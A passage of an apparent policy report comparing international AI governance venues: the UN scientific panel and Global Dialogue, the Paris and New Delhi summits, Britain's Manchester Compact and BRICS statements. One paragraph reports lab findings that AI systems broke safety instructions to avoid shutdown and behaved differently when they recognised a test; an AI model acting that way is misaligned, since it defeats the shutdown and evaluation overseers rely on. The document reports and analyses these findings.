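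|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Governments at the Bletchley summit | General Assembly resolution 79/325 |
| Who writes it | A team under one chair | 40 members with two co-chairs |
| Role of governments | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | Appoint the members |
| Subject | Emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| Policy recommendations | None | None |
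| Secretariat | Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec | UN technology office |

The panel discusses a much wider range of topics, including crop forecasts, eye disease, jobs, energy use, elections and the thousands of languages that AI handles badly. In Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, one translation system turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". For a health ministry in a poor country, such errors may be a more pressing safety problem than a model that deceives its testers.

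The panel gives loss of control less space, but warns that the danger "grows significantly" as people give AI agents (systems that plan and act by themselves) more freedom, and that current oversight cannot manage it. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Some can recognise a test and behave differently during it, so a developer may approve a model that would misbehave in use. The panel adds that AI now helps to build AI, and that people may struggle to control systems that eventually outsmart them.

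The summit report has a section of about eight pages on loss of control, one of eight sections on particular risks. The United Nations report discusses it in scattered paragraphs and at one point lists it beside bias and sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with users. A diplomat could learn from the panel's summary that loss of control is a serious concern, but would need the longer report to study how it might happen.

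This is still a marked change from the General Assembly's two 2024 resolutions, which left out loss of control. A body the Assembly created and appointed has now called the problem unsolved. However, its members wrote in a personal capacity, and their report carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the United Nations or any government. UN diplomats have received the concern as scientific advice but have not yet adopted it as a norm.

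The "non-prescriptive" rule limits how far the panel's advice can go. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought it would politicise the panel's evidence. The rule is hard to follow, though. The panel also wrote that agentic AI "demands action" and that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems, which many governments would regard as policy advice.

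### Shared people and a borrowed idea

Several people have worked on both the summit report and the UN panel. Bengio chairs the summit report and co-chairs the UN panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. At least three other panel members worked on the summit report: Balaraman Ravindran was India's nominee, and Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir were senior advisers. Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, was the UN's nominee to the summit report and now coordinates the panel's secretariat. Mila, which Bengio founded, has noted that several of its members contributed to the UN report.

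The panel also cites the 2026 summit report repeatedly and adopts the "evidence dilemma", but the idea became mainly an argument for speed. Bengio and colleagues had warned against acting either too early or too late. The panel acknowledges that governments may have to decide with too little evidence, but the only harm it spells out is that of waiting too long. At the launch, Secretary-General António Guterres went further and told governments "do not wait", UN News reported.

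This is good evidence that *content* travelled from the summit series to the UN, much stronger than a shared phrase such as "trustworthy AI". The summit report came first, the borrowed idea is specific, and both people and footnotes connect the report to the UN's work.

The case that the UN took the idea of a panel from the summits is weaker. The UN's advisory body was already at work in 2023, the year of Bletchley, and both groups could use the climate panel as a model. Gill was one of the summit report's advisers while the UN body was preparing its proposal, so he may have brought lessons across, but no public evidence establishes that the UN would not have created a panel anyway. The concern about loss of control could also have reached the panel without Bletchley. One of the panel's sources on the subject is a 2015 paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California group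 that worked on the problem years before governments took it up.

The two reports identify many of the same problems, including cyberattacks, biological risks and weak testing before release. Experts at a July 2026 discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues saw views on AI risk converging across venues, partly because of these reports. But the second report cites the first and the same scientist led both, so they should not count as independent confirmations.

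### The first Global Dialogue

The panel presented its findings in Geneva on 6 July 2026, the first day of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, chaired the two-day meeting. More than 3,000 people attended, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The UN invited all 193 member states, but by CADE's figures about 30 did not send a delegation, although Tanner and colleagues describe all 193 as sitting at the same table.

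The organisers spent six months on consultations before the meeting and received more than 1,500 written submissions (United Nations, 2026). Governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups, such as companies and civil society organisations, ranked safety first. eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four thematic sessions, on safety, opportunities, the gap between rich and poor countries, and human rights.

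The co-chairs found four areas of "emerging convergence", which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes:

1. AI can support development and improve lives, provided that governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
2. Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions decide which countries can develop and govern AI, so closing them will take investment and cooperation.
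3. Governments and companies must consider human rights at every stage of AI's life, and the protection of children in particular.
4. Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring the different efforts together.

The list covers safety only in a limited way. The third area covers harm to children, which is a safety problem, and the first refers to risks in general. None of the four mentions testing, dangerous capabilities or loss of control, though the panel had discussed all of them. The governments' own ranking probably explains much of this. Delegates may still have discussed these subjects, since a list of agreements leaves out whatever remained in dispute. Some of the experts whom Tanner and colleagues quote thought the panel had helped to extend the UN's discussion from capacity-building into safety and security.

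Guterres had wanted the UN's priorities for AI to include safety, capacity, transparency and "red lines", meaning uses that governments should ban outright, according to UN Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust*. He also proposed a pledge on child safety and renewed his call for controls on autonomous weapons, which are outside the Dialogue's mandate. Of these proposals, only child safety is clearly reflected in the co-chairs' four areas, and it is also the one that governments would find hardest to oppose in public.

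In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil society coalitions complained that women and Indigenous peoples had too little voice and that there were few chances to engage governments directly. They urged the co-chairs to endorse a precautionary approach and to name uses of AI that states should prohibit or suspend, including mass biometric surveillance, social scoring, and systems that meaningfully increase the threat of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The four areas of convergence include neither precaution nor prohibition.

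The coalitions also asked for stronger links between the Dialogue and the AI summits, so that each could build on the other's work. At present the main link is scientific. The panel names the summits, Shanghai's World Artificial Intelligence Conference and Russia's AI Journey conference as places where governments, scientists and developers already talk. It considers them all too partial and irregular, and suggests a UN platform as a complement.

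Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, made the more basic criticism that the organisers treated access to AI as good in itself and paid too little attention to who profits from its spread. They also found that the meeting largely avoided domestic surveillance and war, seldom identified the companies and governments responsible for harm, and had no power to enforce anything. They are plainly right about enforcement. Their first criticism is less convincing, because many of the governments that asked for capacity were from poorer countries, which have good reason to want a technology that others already use.

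The second session, in New York in May 2027, has a harder task because resolution 79/325 requires its co-chairs to consult governments and agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. The Geneva co-chairs wrote their own summary, which no government had to accept. If the common understandings mention testing or loss of control, states will have negotiated that inclusion. The Assembly can then decide whether to continue the panel and the Dialogue when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, in the session that opens in September 2027.

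### Support without the United States

China backs both UN bodies, and BRICS leaders have endorsed the panel. Chinese state media have covered both scientific reports. China Daily quoted Bengio on the 2026 summit report, and two days after the panel published its findings, the World Internet Conference's pages on the newspaper's site carried the news (China Daily (2026)). At an ITU summit in Geneva the same week, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology launched an initiative to pool tests of AI models. This all suits China, which can count on support from many developing countries at the UN.

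That support has limits. China asked for capacity-building to be the core issue, a purpose nearly everyone agrees on, so its backing is not evidence that it accepts the findings on loss of control. China is also not on the panel's published list of donors, which consists of Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, an American philanthropic organisation. The panel depends on such contributions because the resolution provided no new money.

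The American government rejects global governance of AI. It has objected to the panel and the Dialogue as intrusions on sovereignty, and Common Dreams reported that it opposed AI rules at the New Delhi summit in the same month as the UN vote. Aneja and Gupta describe the United States as outside the Dialogue or at its edge. It was at the edge, because a White House adviser attended and spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty.

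Meanwhile, the United States launched its own venue in December 2025, Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on supply chains for chips, AI and minerals. At the group's June 2026 summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. Other governments have not treated this as a choice between the US and UN venues, although it looks like forum shopping. Costa Rica, which helped to negotiate resolution 79/325, joined Pax Silica that month. So did El Salvador, whose ambassador was about to co-chair the Dialogue, and Germany, one of the panel's donors.

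The practice of asking independent scientists for a regular assessment of AI has clearly spread in one sense, even though the United States, one of its first backers, has withdrawn its support. The practice now has a mandate from the General Assembly and includes countries that were never at Bletchley Park. The UN panel also needs little from the American government to do its work, since it reviews published research and has two American members.

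The findings will be harder to use without the United States, the most obvious of Finnemore and Sikkink's "critical states" here. According to the United Nations report, it has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI clusters, against 15 per cent for China. The panel also found that government experts mostly see the test results that developers choose to share. The panel cannot compel an American company to disclose more, and the US government, which could, has rejected the panel's authority.

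Neither report has yet clearly led a government to change its rules or a company to hold back a model. It is too early to expect this from the UN panel. The summit report has had longer, but its influence is hard to separate from that of the research it summarises, which companies and regulators can read for themselves.

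## Paris and New Delhi: what the summits kept of safety

Scientists brought the concern about loss of control from the AI summits to the UN, while governments at the summits wrote less and less about it in their declarations. The texts from Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026 deal mostly with access, skills and growth, which developing countries and China had emphasised at the UN. The language of development and sovereignty may therefore have come to the summits from other venues as attention to safety declined.

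### Paris: credit for past work on safety

France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. Signatories to the joint statement set six priorities (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025): wider access to AI, trustworthy AI, innovation without concentrated markets, good effects on jobs, environmental sustainability, and international cooperation. They also announced a platform to support AI in the public interest and welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency.

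The signatories gave safety one short paragraph near the end of their statement. They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits as "essential in progressing international cooperation on AI safety" and noted the voluntary commitments launched there. They promised only to keep working on transparency and on AI's risks to reliable information. They did not mention frontier AI, catastrophic harm or loss of control. They also did not address whether companies had published the safety frameworks promised at Seoul, although the deadline for doing so fell at this summit.

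Fifty-eight countries, including China, signed the Paris statement, as did the European Union and the African Union Commission. The signatories named Shanghai's World Artificial Intelligence Conference among the next places to follow up on their commitments, so a summit in a Western capital gave a Chinese-led venue some recognition. But they left China's Global AI Governance Initiative out of their long list of existing efforts, which includes work by the UN, the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7.

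The United States and Britain declined to sign the statement (Hamrakura, 2025, *AI Action Summit Calls for Human-Centric Approach*). The British government said it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address AI's challenge to national security. The American position is clearest in Vice President J.D. Vance's Paris speech, in which he dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" (Brookings, 2026, *Sovereignty, safety, and scale*). Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, later described the speech as an attempt to turn the conversation "from safety to opportunity" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*).

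The statement contains so little about safety that dislike of safety would be an odd reason to reject it. Other passages were probably bigger obstacles for Washington. The signatories reaffirmed their support for the UN's planned scientific panel and Global Dialogue, and called for AI that is sustainable and "human rights based". A year later the United States voted against the panel, and Kratsios criticised "risk-focused obsessions, such as climate or equity". If these passages were the main obstacle, the United States found too much in the text about global governance and social goals, while Britain found it too weak on security.

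### The New Delhi Declaration

India hosted the next summit from 16 to 21 February 2026 and opened it to the public. The *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, which India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published, has seven pillars, or "chakras":

- Democratising AI resources, with a charter on affordable access
- Economic growth and social good, with a collection of successful AI uses for other countries to copy
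- Secure and trusted AI, with a shared store of technical tools and benchmarks
- Science, with a network of research institutions
- Access for social empowerment, with a platform for exchanging practical knowledge
- Human capital, with principles for retraining workers
- Resilience, innovation and efficiency, with principles for AI that uses less energy

The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the short declaration. The signatories only "take note of" most of the schemes, the same phrase G20 ministers used in 2019 for the OECD's policy recommendations. The declaration therefore requires almost as little on development as it does on safety. It specifies no funding and creates no duty to share computing power.

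Its passage on security is very cautious. The signatories note that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". They recognise the importance of security in AI systems, voluntary measures led by industry, technical solutions, and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation", but they do not describe anything that might go wrong. "Security" could mean protecting an AI system from hackers, protecting people from the system, or both. The Trusted AI Commons, a shared store of tools and benchmarks, is more practical and could help countries without a testing institute.

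The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft sent to EU governments on 10 February, already contains this passage word for word, so the delegations did not negotiate it in New Delhi. The draft does not show which government wanted such careful wording.

| Subject | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries that agreed | 28, including China and the United States | 58, including China | 90, including China and the United States |
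| Most capable models | "Frontier AI" and its potential for catastrophic harm | No mention | No mention |
| Safety | The main subject | Praise for earlier summits; work on transparency | The word does not appear; "security" does |
| Human rights | Three mentions | AI should be "human rights based" | No mention |
| Developing countries | Capacity-building and the digital divide | The first of six priorities | Most of the text |
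| National autonomy | Policies to suit each country's circumstances and laws | "Ownership" of national strategies | "Respecting national sovereignty" |

On 20 February India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, expected at least 70 signatories to the New Delhi declaration, according to Perrigo's *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (2026). A day later, 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed it, according to Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026). IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then raised the total from 88 to 91. The ministry's list now has 92 names: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel are all on it.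 Twelve African countries endorsed the text, compared with seven in Paris, although Nigeria and South Africa, which signed in Paris, are not on the New Delhi list.

Ninety countries support the declaration, well above the third of all states at which Finnemore and Sikkink expect a norm to start spreading rapidly. They include the United States and China, the two critical states for any norm about frontier AI. No earlier summit text had both advantages. But the declaration contains no norm about frontier AI, so its wide support doesn't help spread one.

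### The two AI powers in New Delhi

Neither the United States nor China sent its head of state, according to NBC News' *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*. Kratsios led the American delegation and told the other governments, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He welcomed the summit series' shift from "safety" to "action" to "impact", but doubted it was much more than cosmetic. In his view, policies that focus on safety and "speculative risks" protect established companies and shut developing countries out of the AI economy.

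Kratsios instead offered those countries American technology, with financing from several US agencies and Peace Corps volunteers with technical skills. A further programme would include foreign companies in American export packages. This was a form of capacity-building, but one that would also sell American chips and models.

The American endorsement of the declaration looks surprising after his speech, especially given the refusal in Paris. Brookings suggests that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing binding rules and new international bodies. The declaration supports this reading because, unlike the Paris statement, it does not mention the UN panel or the Global Dialogue. It also repeatedly uses the word "voluntary", which left the American government with very little to object to.

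Perrigo's description of China as "all but absent" from the summit, which took place in the week of the Chinese New Year, is a little too strong. Chen Jiachang, a vice minister of science and technology, spoke at the plenary session, presented the Global AI Governance Initiative and promised to help implement China's UN resolution on capacity-building, according to I-AIIG (2026), an institute at Tsinghua University. Chinese officials also held bilateral talks.

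But China did much less in New Delhi than it had in Paris, where it launched its counterpart to the safety institutes. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), found that China sent a smaller delegation, gave fewer speeches and mostly repeated familiar positions. Chen promoted that year's Shanghai conference but did not mention the world AI cooperation organisation that China had proposed in 2025. The holiday may explain some of this. China also had little reason to add to the prestige of a regional rival's summit when its own conference was five months away.

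### Did the development language come from outside?

The Bletchley signatories had already endorsed capacity-building, but it remained marginal until the Paris and New Delhi summits made it central. The Paris signatories cited the UN General Assembly's resolutions and the Global Digital Compact, which is good evidence that the UN's work had influenced the summits. However, they did not specify which resolutions, and both the American-led and the Chinese-led resolutions of 2024 supported help for developing countries, so the citation cannot show that China in particular changed the agenda.

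China had a direct route into the New Delhi negotiations. According to I-AIIG, Liang Zheng of Tsinghua University was China's expert in the working group on resilience, innovation and efficiency, and made detailed recommendations on the summit's final documents. He is the kind of carrier the diffusion tests require. We do not know which of his recommendations, if any, the Indian organisers accepted.

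Support for open source is another possible case of Chinese influence. China had asked for it at Bletchley Park without success. The Paris statement later included support for "open AI models", and the New Delhi signatories agreed that open-source applications can help AI spread "where appropriate". The hosts' own interests explain this at least as well. France is home to Mistral, which publishes open models, and India wanted affordable technology that it could adapt to its many languages.

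The case for Chinese influence is weakest on sovereignty. In its 2023 Initiative, China asked suppliers of AI to respect the sovereignty of the countries they sell to, but at New Delhi almost every government used the word in its own way. IAPS found that India meant building its own AI capability, France meant independence from concentrated technological power, and the United States meant using American technology under local control. India could therefore put "national sovereignty" in the declaration without settling whether a country that runs its hospitals on American models is sovereign.

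These changes resemble localisation, since each host adapted an existing summit series to its own ambitions. France emphasised public-interest AI and sustainability, and India emphasised affordable access and uses of AI that poorer countries could copy. Ideas from the UN helped, but each host's freedom to set the agenda seems to have mattered more than any campaign by a rival venue.

### What companies promised in India

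On 19 February the Indian government announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. According to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*, the participants included seven companies that had signed the Seoul commitments (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and four Indian participants (BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket). The consultancy lists no Chinese company, although Zhipu had signed at Seoul.

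The companies promised to share anonymised, aggregated data on how people use AI, so that governments can study its effects on jobs, skills and productivity, as IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* explains. They also promised to strengthen tests of how well their models work in different languages and cultural settings.

The New Delhi commitments would lead a company to check whether its model answers a farmer as well in Tamil as in English, and to publish figures on how many people use it for work. They contain nothing like the promise companies made at Seoul to withhold a model if they could not control its severe risks.

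IAPS called the New Delhi commitments a "retreat" from Seoul, and Perrigo pointed out that they do not overtly mention the earlier summits' work on risk. "Retreat" fits the agenda better than the companies' obligations, because nobody cancelled the Seoul commitments in New Delhi. Several companies had also failed to keep their Seoul promises, so the practical loss was smaller than comparing the two texts suggests.

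Testing in more languages also has some value for safety, because it could catch errors like the mistranslated medical term in the UN panel's report. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls the promise the first of its kind and credits years of research and advocacy for it, but acknowledges that it is not binding. The promise could prevent a narrower range of harms than the Seoul commitments, but it covers people whom those commitments largely overlooked.

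### Did wider membership cost the series its safety content?

Wider participation may have reduced the summits' safety content, because a declaration by consensus can include only what every government accepts, and each new participant is another potential objector. Most of the newcomers have no frontier developers, so they gain little from rules about when to withhold a model and a good deal from cheaper access. The record seems to fit this argument, since the number of countries rose from 28 to 58 to 90 while the safety content shrank. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) called the New Delhi summit too crowded, "with too many agendas", and recommended developing solutions in smaller groups before taking them to large gatherings.

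The UN's record is a problem for this argument. No member of the General Assembly opposed the clauses on testing and incident reporting in the American-led resolution of March 2024, so poorer countries were evidently willing to accept safety measures alongside promises of help. Broad membership may help explain why the summits dropped frontier AI and catastrophic harm, which that resolution also omitted, but it does not explain why they dropped testing and even the word "safe".

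A change of government in Washington fits that part better. The American-led resolution of 2024 promoted "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, while the New Delhi text has "secure, trustworthy and robust". Between the two, the United States removed "safety" from the name of its AI institute. The American government may have insisted on the new wording, or the Indian organisers may have anticipated what it would sign. India's preference for development made either easier.

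Defenders of the wider agenda can point out that the United States, after refusing to sign a joint text in Paris, signed one in New Delhi alongside China, Russia and Iran. In the NBC News report, Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute welcomed India's rejection of the idea that AI is only a race between the United States and China. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads an AI auditing company, told Perrigo that India had made it credible to talk about happiness and welfare at an AI summit. A series of summits devoted only to catastrophic risk might by now have lost the American government's participation altogether and given most developing countries little reason to attend.

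Safety also remained a topic in New Delhi outside the declaration. Yoshua Bengio presented the second International AI Safety Report at the summit. Brookings found lively discussion of testing in side events, including the problem that models are becoming too capable for the benchmarks meant to measure them. A Tsinghua researcher from the Chinese delegation joined an official side event on the science of frontier AI safety, so the summit still gave Chinese and Western specialists a place to meet. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that early forms of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away and called for an international body modelled on the nuclear inspectorate. The governments took up neither point in their declaration.

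The defence is stronger as an argument for keeping the venue going than as an argument about norms, because the rivals were able to sign the same text by leaving out whatever they disagreed about. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Perrigo that frontier development is so concentrated in the United States, with a little in China, that other countries have hardly any leverage over it. If he is right, ninety signatures are useful for frontier safety only insofar as they help bring those two governments to a later, more specific agreement.

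Including more governments did not always bring in a wider range of voices. Alanoca and Okolo (2026) report criticism of corporate influence over the summit and of the physical exclusion of civil society. They also describe calls for a change of course at Geneva.

### Geneva and the Manchester Compact

Switzerland will hold the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a notice from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The organisers' two priorities are to use AI for prosperity and progress for all and to foster its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The word "safe" has returned, but it applies to how people use AI, and the notice does not mention how companies develop or test frontier models. The government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN,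 to help shape the agenda. Preparatory meetings will be open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society, which could address some of the criticism of the New Delhi summit.

Britain, which started the summit series, is taking its new proposal on human control to the G20 instead. Prime Minister Andy Burnham pitched the country as an honest broker for a global AI agreement in September 2026, as Stanciuc reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026). On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims for a "Manchester Compact":

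- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham's main worry is that AI systems may soon improve themselves without human direction, in ways that people cannot fully understand or be sure of controlling. This revives the concern about control that the Bletchley signatories raised and the later summit declarations dropped. The demand that people *always* keep control is closer to China's 2023 Initiative than to the Bletchley Declaration, which refers only to "appropriate human oversight". There is no sign that Britain borrowed it from China, and Burnham attributed his concern to talks with Britain's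 AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies. Still, China would find it awkward to oppose a principle it had proposed itself.

The G20 has practical advantages for this purpose. It includes the United States, China, India and the EU, but is small enough for detailed negotiation, and its members have agreed on AI principles before. But it works by consensus, so one government can block a text. Under the American presidency in 2026, the G20 produced a very different document, *The AI Prosperity Compact* (G20 Research Group, 2026), which focuses on productivity, competitiveness and industrial growth. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), summarising a Politico report, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable among the obstacles to Britain's plan.

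The AI Security Institute intends to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham will host the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to Barker's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026). The British government has put international agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Slow negotiations could therefore also delay new rules in Britain.

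## BRICS: the Rio statement of 2025 and the New Delhi declaration of 2026

India chaired BRICS and hosted the AI Impact Summit in 2026, so comparing the texts from the two venues is an unusually direct way to check whether wording passes between them. No Western government belongs to BRICS, so its texts also suggest what Russia, China and the large developing countries will agree to when they do not need an American or European signature.

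### How BRICS decides, and its first steps on AI

Brazil, Russia, India and China set up the group in 2006, and South Africa joined in 2011. *Greater BRICS AI Cooperation from a Global South Perspective* (Jiang, 2026), a Fudan University report, counts 11 members after Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates joined in 2024 and 2025. On that count, the members have nearly half the world's people and about 28 per cent of its economic output. Other counts leave out Saudi Arabia. In their main declaration from the 2025 summit in Rio de Janeiro, the leaders welcomed ten "partner countries", including Nigeria, Malaysia and Vietnam, which take part without full membership (BRICS, 2025).

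BRICS has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat. The chair rotates each year, and the members decide by consensus, so any of them can block a sentence. In May 2026 the foreign ministers failed to agree on a joint statement because they were divided over the war in Iran. India issued a chair's statement instead, which lcbackerblog (2026) reproduced in *Chair’s Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers’ Meeting*. Footnotes record that "a member" had reservations about two paragraphs on the Middle East, but the paragraph on AI has no such footnote. In September the leaders adopted a declaration by consensus after negotiations over differences between Iran and the UAE, according to Business Standard's *Brics adopts Delhi Declaration by consensus* (2026). AI seems to be one of the easier subjects for this group, partly because its AI texts require so little of any member.

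Chinese leaders proposed most of BRICS's early work on AI. At the Johannesburg summit in August 2023, two months before he announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, Xi Jinping said the members had agreed to launch an AI study group. He wanted them to exchange information and technology, guard against risks and develop widely accepted standards. At the 2024 summit in Kazan, Russia, he announced a China-BRICS centre for AI development and cooperation. China Daily's *BRICS pivotal in formulating AI rules* (2026) reports that the centre has held 55 events to match AI suppliers with customers and has trained 105 senior officials from 58 countries. Most of those countries are outside BRICS. The article does not mention the study group, and the work it describes at the centre is commerce and training rather than safety.

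### The Leaders' Statement of July 2025

BRICS leaders issued their Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence in Rio, when Brazil held the chair. It was the group's first agreement on AI among heads of state and government. The leaders called its contents "guidelines", set no deadlines and asked nobody to monitor compliance.

The BRICS leaders wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, and wrote that governments must avoid fragmentation and duplication "at all costs". They thought the growing number of initiatives could worsen a "legitimacy gap". They did not name any initiatives, but the complaint fits the G7 and the summit series, which most developing countries had no part in starting. It also fits the world AI cooperation organisation that China proposed later the same month. The leaders had also recognised the "complementary roles" of regional and other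 frameworks, which left room for such projects.

BRICS members also promised to seek a common position on the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue, which the General Assembly did not create until August. The guidelines "strictly refer" to non-military AI, and less than two weeks later UN negotiators applied the same limit to the panel and the Dialogue. BRICS members may have pressed for the change in New York, since they had promised to coordinate in other forums. But both of the General Assembly's 2024 resolutions on AI had already excluded military uses, which is enough to explain why the limit appears in both places.

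The leaders gave sovereignty nearly as much weight as they gave the UN. They affirmed every country's right to write its own AI rules, build its own capacity and pursue "technological autonomy", and wanted global governance to operate "under national regulatory frameworks". A government could cite this language to refuse foreign inspection of its AI developers, and nothing in the statement would oblige it to inspect them itself.

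Some of the wording probably came from China's Initiative. The leaders based AI governance on "the rights and interests of humanity", the same unusual phrase that China had used in 2023 in place of "human rights". The Rio statement doesn't use the term "human rights" either, although it does mention "fundamental rights". China belongs to BRICS and had spent almost two years promoting the Initiative, so it had an obvious way to introduce the phrase. Other Chinese demands reappear in a milder form. For example, the attack on "unilateral coercive measures" became a wish to "avoid barriers to global AI development and supply chains". However, the statement never names the Initiative, and the one AI ethics text it singles out is UNESCO's Recommendation. The statement also covers copyright, working conditions and bias at much greater length than the Initiative, so China was clearly not the only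 author.

The leaders encouraged open-source development partly so that researchers and organisations can "scrutinize, audit, and contribute to" safe and trusted systems, a safety argument that the Initiative lacks. The argument is reasonable, since outsiders can examine an open model without its developer's permission. But the leaders did not mention the risk that a criminal can download the same model and remove its safeguards. China's UN resolution of 2024 was more balanced on this point.

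The passage on human control calls for "ultimate authority and oversight from humans", which is stronger than the "appropriate human oversight" of the Bletchley Declaration but weaker than the Initiative's demand that AI always remain under human control. UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation already contained the idea, so the leaders need not have taken it from a more recent source. They did not say who should exercise this authority or how a developer could prove that people still had it.

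The BRICS leaders' examples of malicious use are fraud, computer attacks, cybercrime and data manipulation. They don't mention biological weapons, a main concern at Bletchley Park. The leaders did want developers to design AI systems so that people can detect and prevent misuse, which is more practical than most of the statement's demands. They also called for independent audits, but only of bias, so auditors would have no mandate to check whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. Chinese and Emirati companies had promised more at Seoul in 2024, when they agreed to set thresholds for severe risks.

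### Prudence about artificial general intelligence

Near the end of their statement, under the heading "A Prudent Approach is Needed Towards AGI", the leaders discussed artificial general intelligence. They did not define the term, which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Declarations from the AI summits had avoided the term. Earlier ones referred to "frontier AI", and later ones did not single out any kind of model.

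The leaders wrote that AGI "concentrated in the hands of a few actors" could worsen inequality and create "new forms of technological dependence". They did not warn that it could escape human control, a common concern in the Western debate. They wanted researchers to develop AGI ethically and responsibly so that it would speed up economic growth, especially in developing countries. The sentence on ultimate human authority is in a different part of the statement and is not linked to AGI.

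Prudence therefore means something different in practice here. If a company built an AGI and gave a copy to every government, no small group would hold the technology, which would remove the danger the BRICS leaders described. But this could increase the risk of losing control, because there would be more copies to supervise and no way to recall them all. If governments instead confined AGI to two or three closely guarded laboratories, supervision would be easier, but most of the world would depend on whoever ran the laboratories, which is what the leaders feared.

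Their fear is just as serious, because the United States and China have most of the computing power in the largest AI clusters, so a few actors would probably control the first such systems. Some of those actors might be Chinese, and the paragraph makes no exception for them. For Ethiopia, depending on a Chinese model may seem much like depending on an American one. INSA's *Joint Statement for the BRICS Science Academies Forum 2026* (2026) also warns that the concentration of AI capability in a few countries and firms is deepening the digital divide.

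The paragraph looks like localisation as Acharya describes it. The leaders took an outside idea, that AGI calls for special caution, and attached it to their governments' existing beliefs about development and dependence. The reworked idea strengthens those beliefs, because the more powerful AGI might be, the stronger the case for sharing it.

The origin of the idea is harder to establish. Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and the UAE had all endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, so their officials knew the argument about loss of control and probably left it out of the BRICS paragraph deliberately. But AI companies had made AGI their public goal years earlier, and anyone who read the news in 2025 knew the term. The paragraph shares no specific provision with a summit text. It is good evidence that developing countries reshaped a widely known idea, but it does little to show that the idea reached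 them through the summits.

### What the leaders kept and dropped in New Delhi

The BRICS leaders' New Delhi declaration of 12 September 2026 discusses AI in relation to energy, finance, health, education and intellectual property, according to webindia123's *BRICS Delhi Declaration puts AI at the heart of cooperation on growth* (2026). The main paragraph on AI closely follows the one the foreign ministers agreed on in May. In it, the leaders describe AI as an "immense opportunity" for growth and call for international cooperation on access, energy efficiency, science and trustworthy technology. They also congratulate India on the AI Impact Summit and acknowledge the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai.

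The leaders promised to implement the Rio statement. They repeated its concern about AI models that misrepresent poorly documented cultures, its call to pay copyright holders fairly, and a general wish to reduce risks. In the passage on education, they asked for "safe, ethical and human-centred" use of AI.

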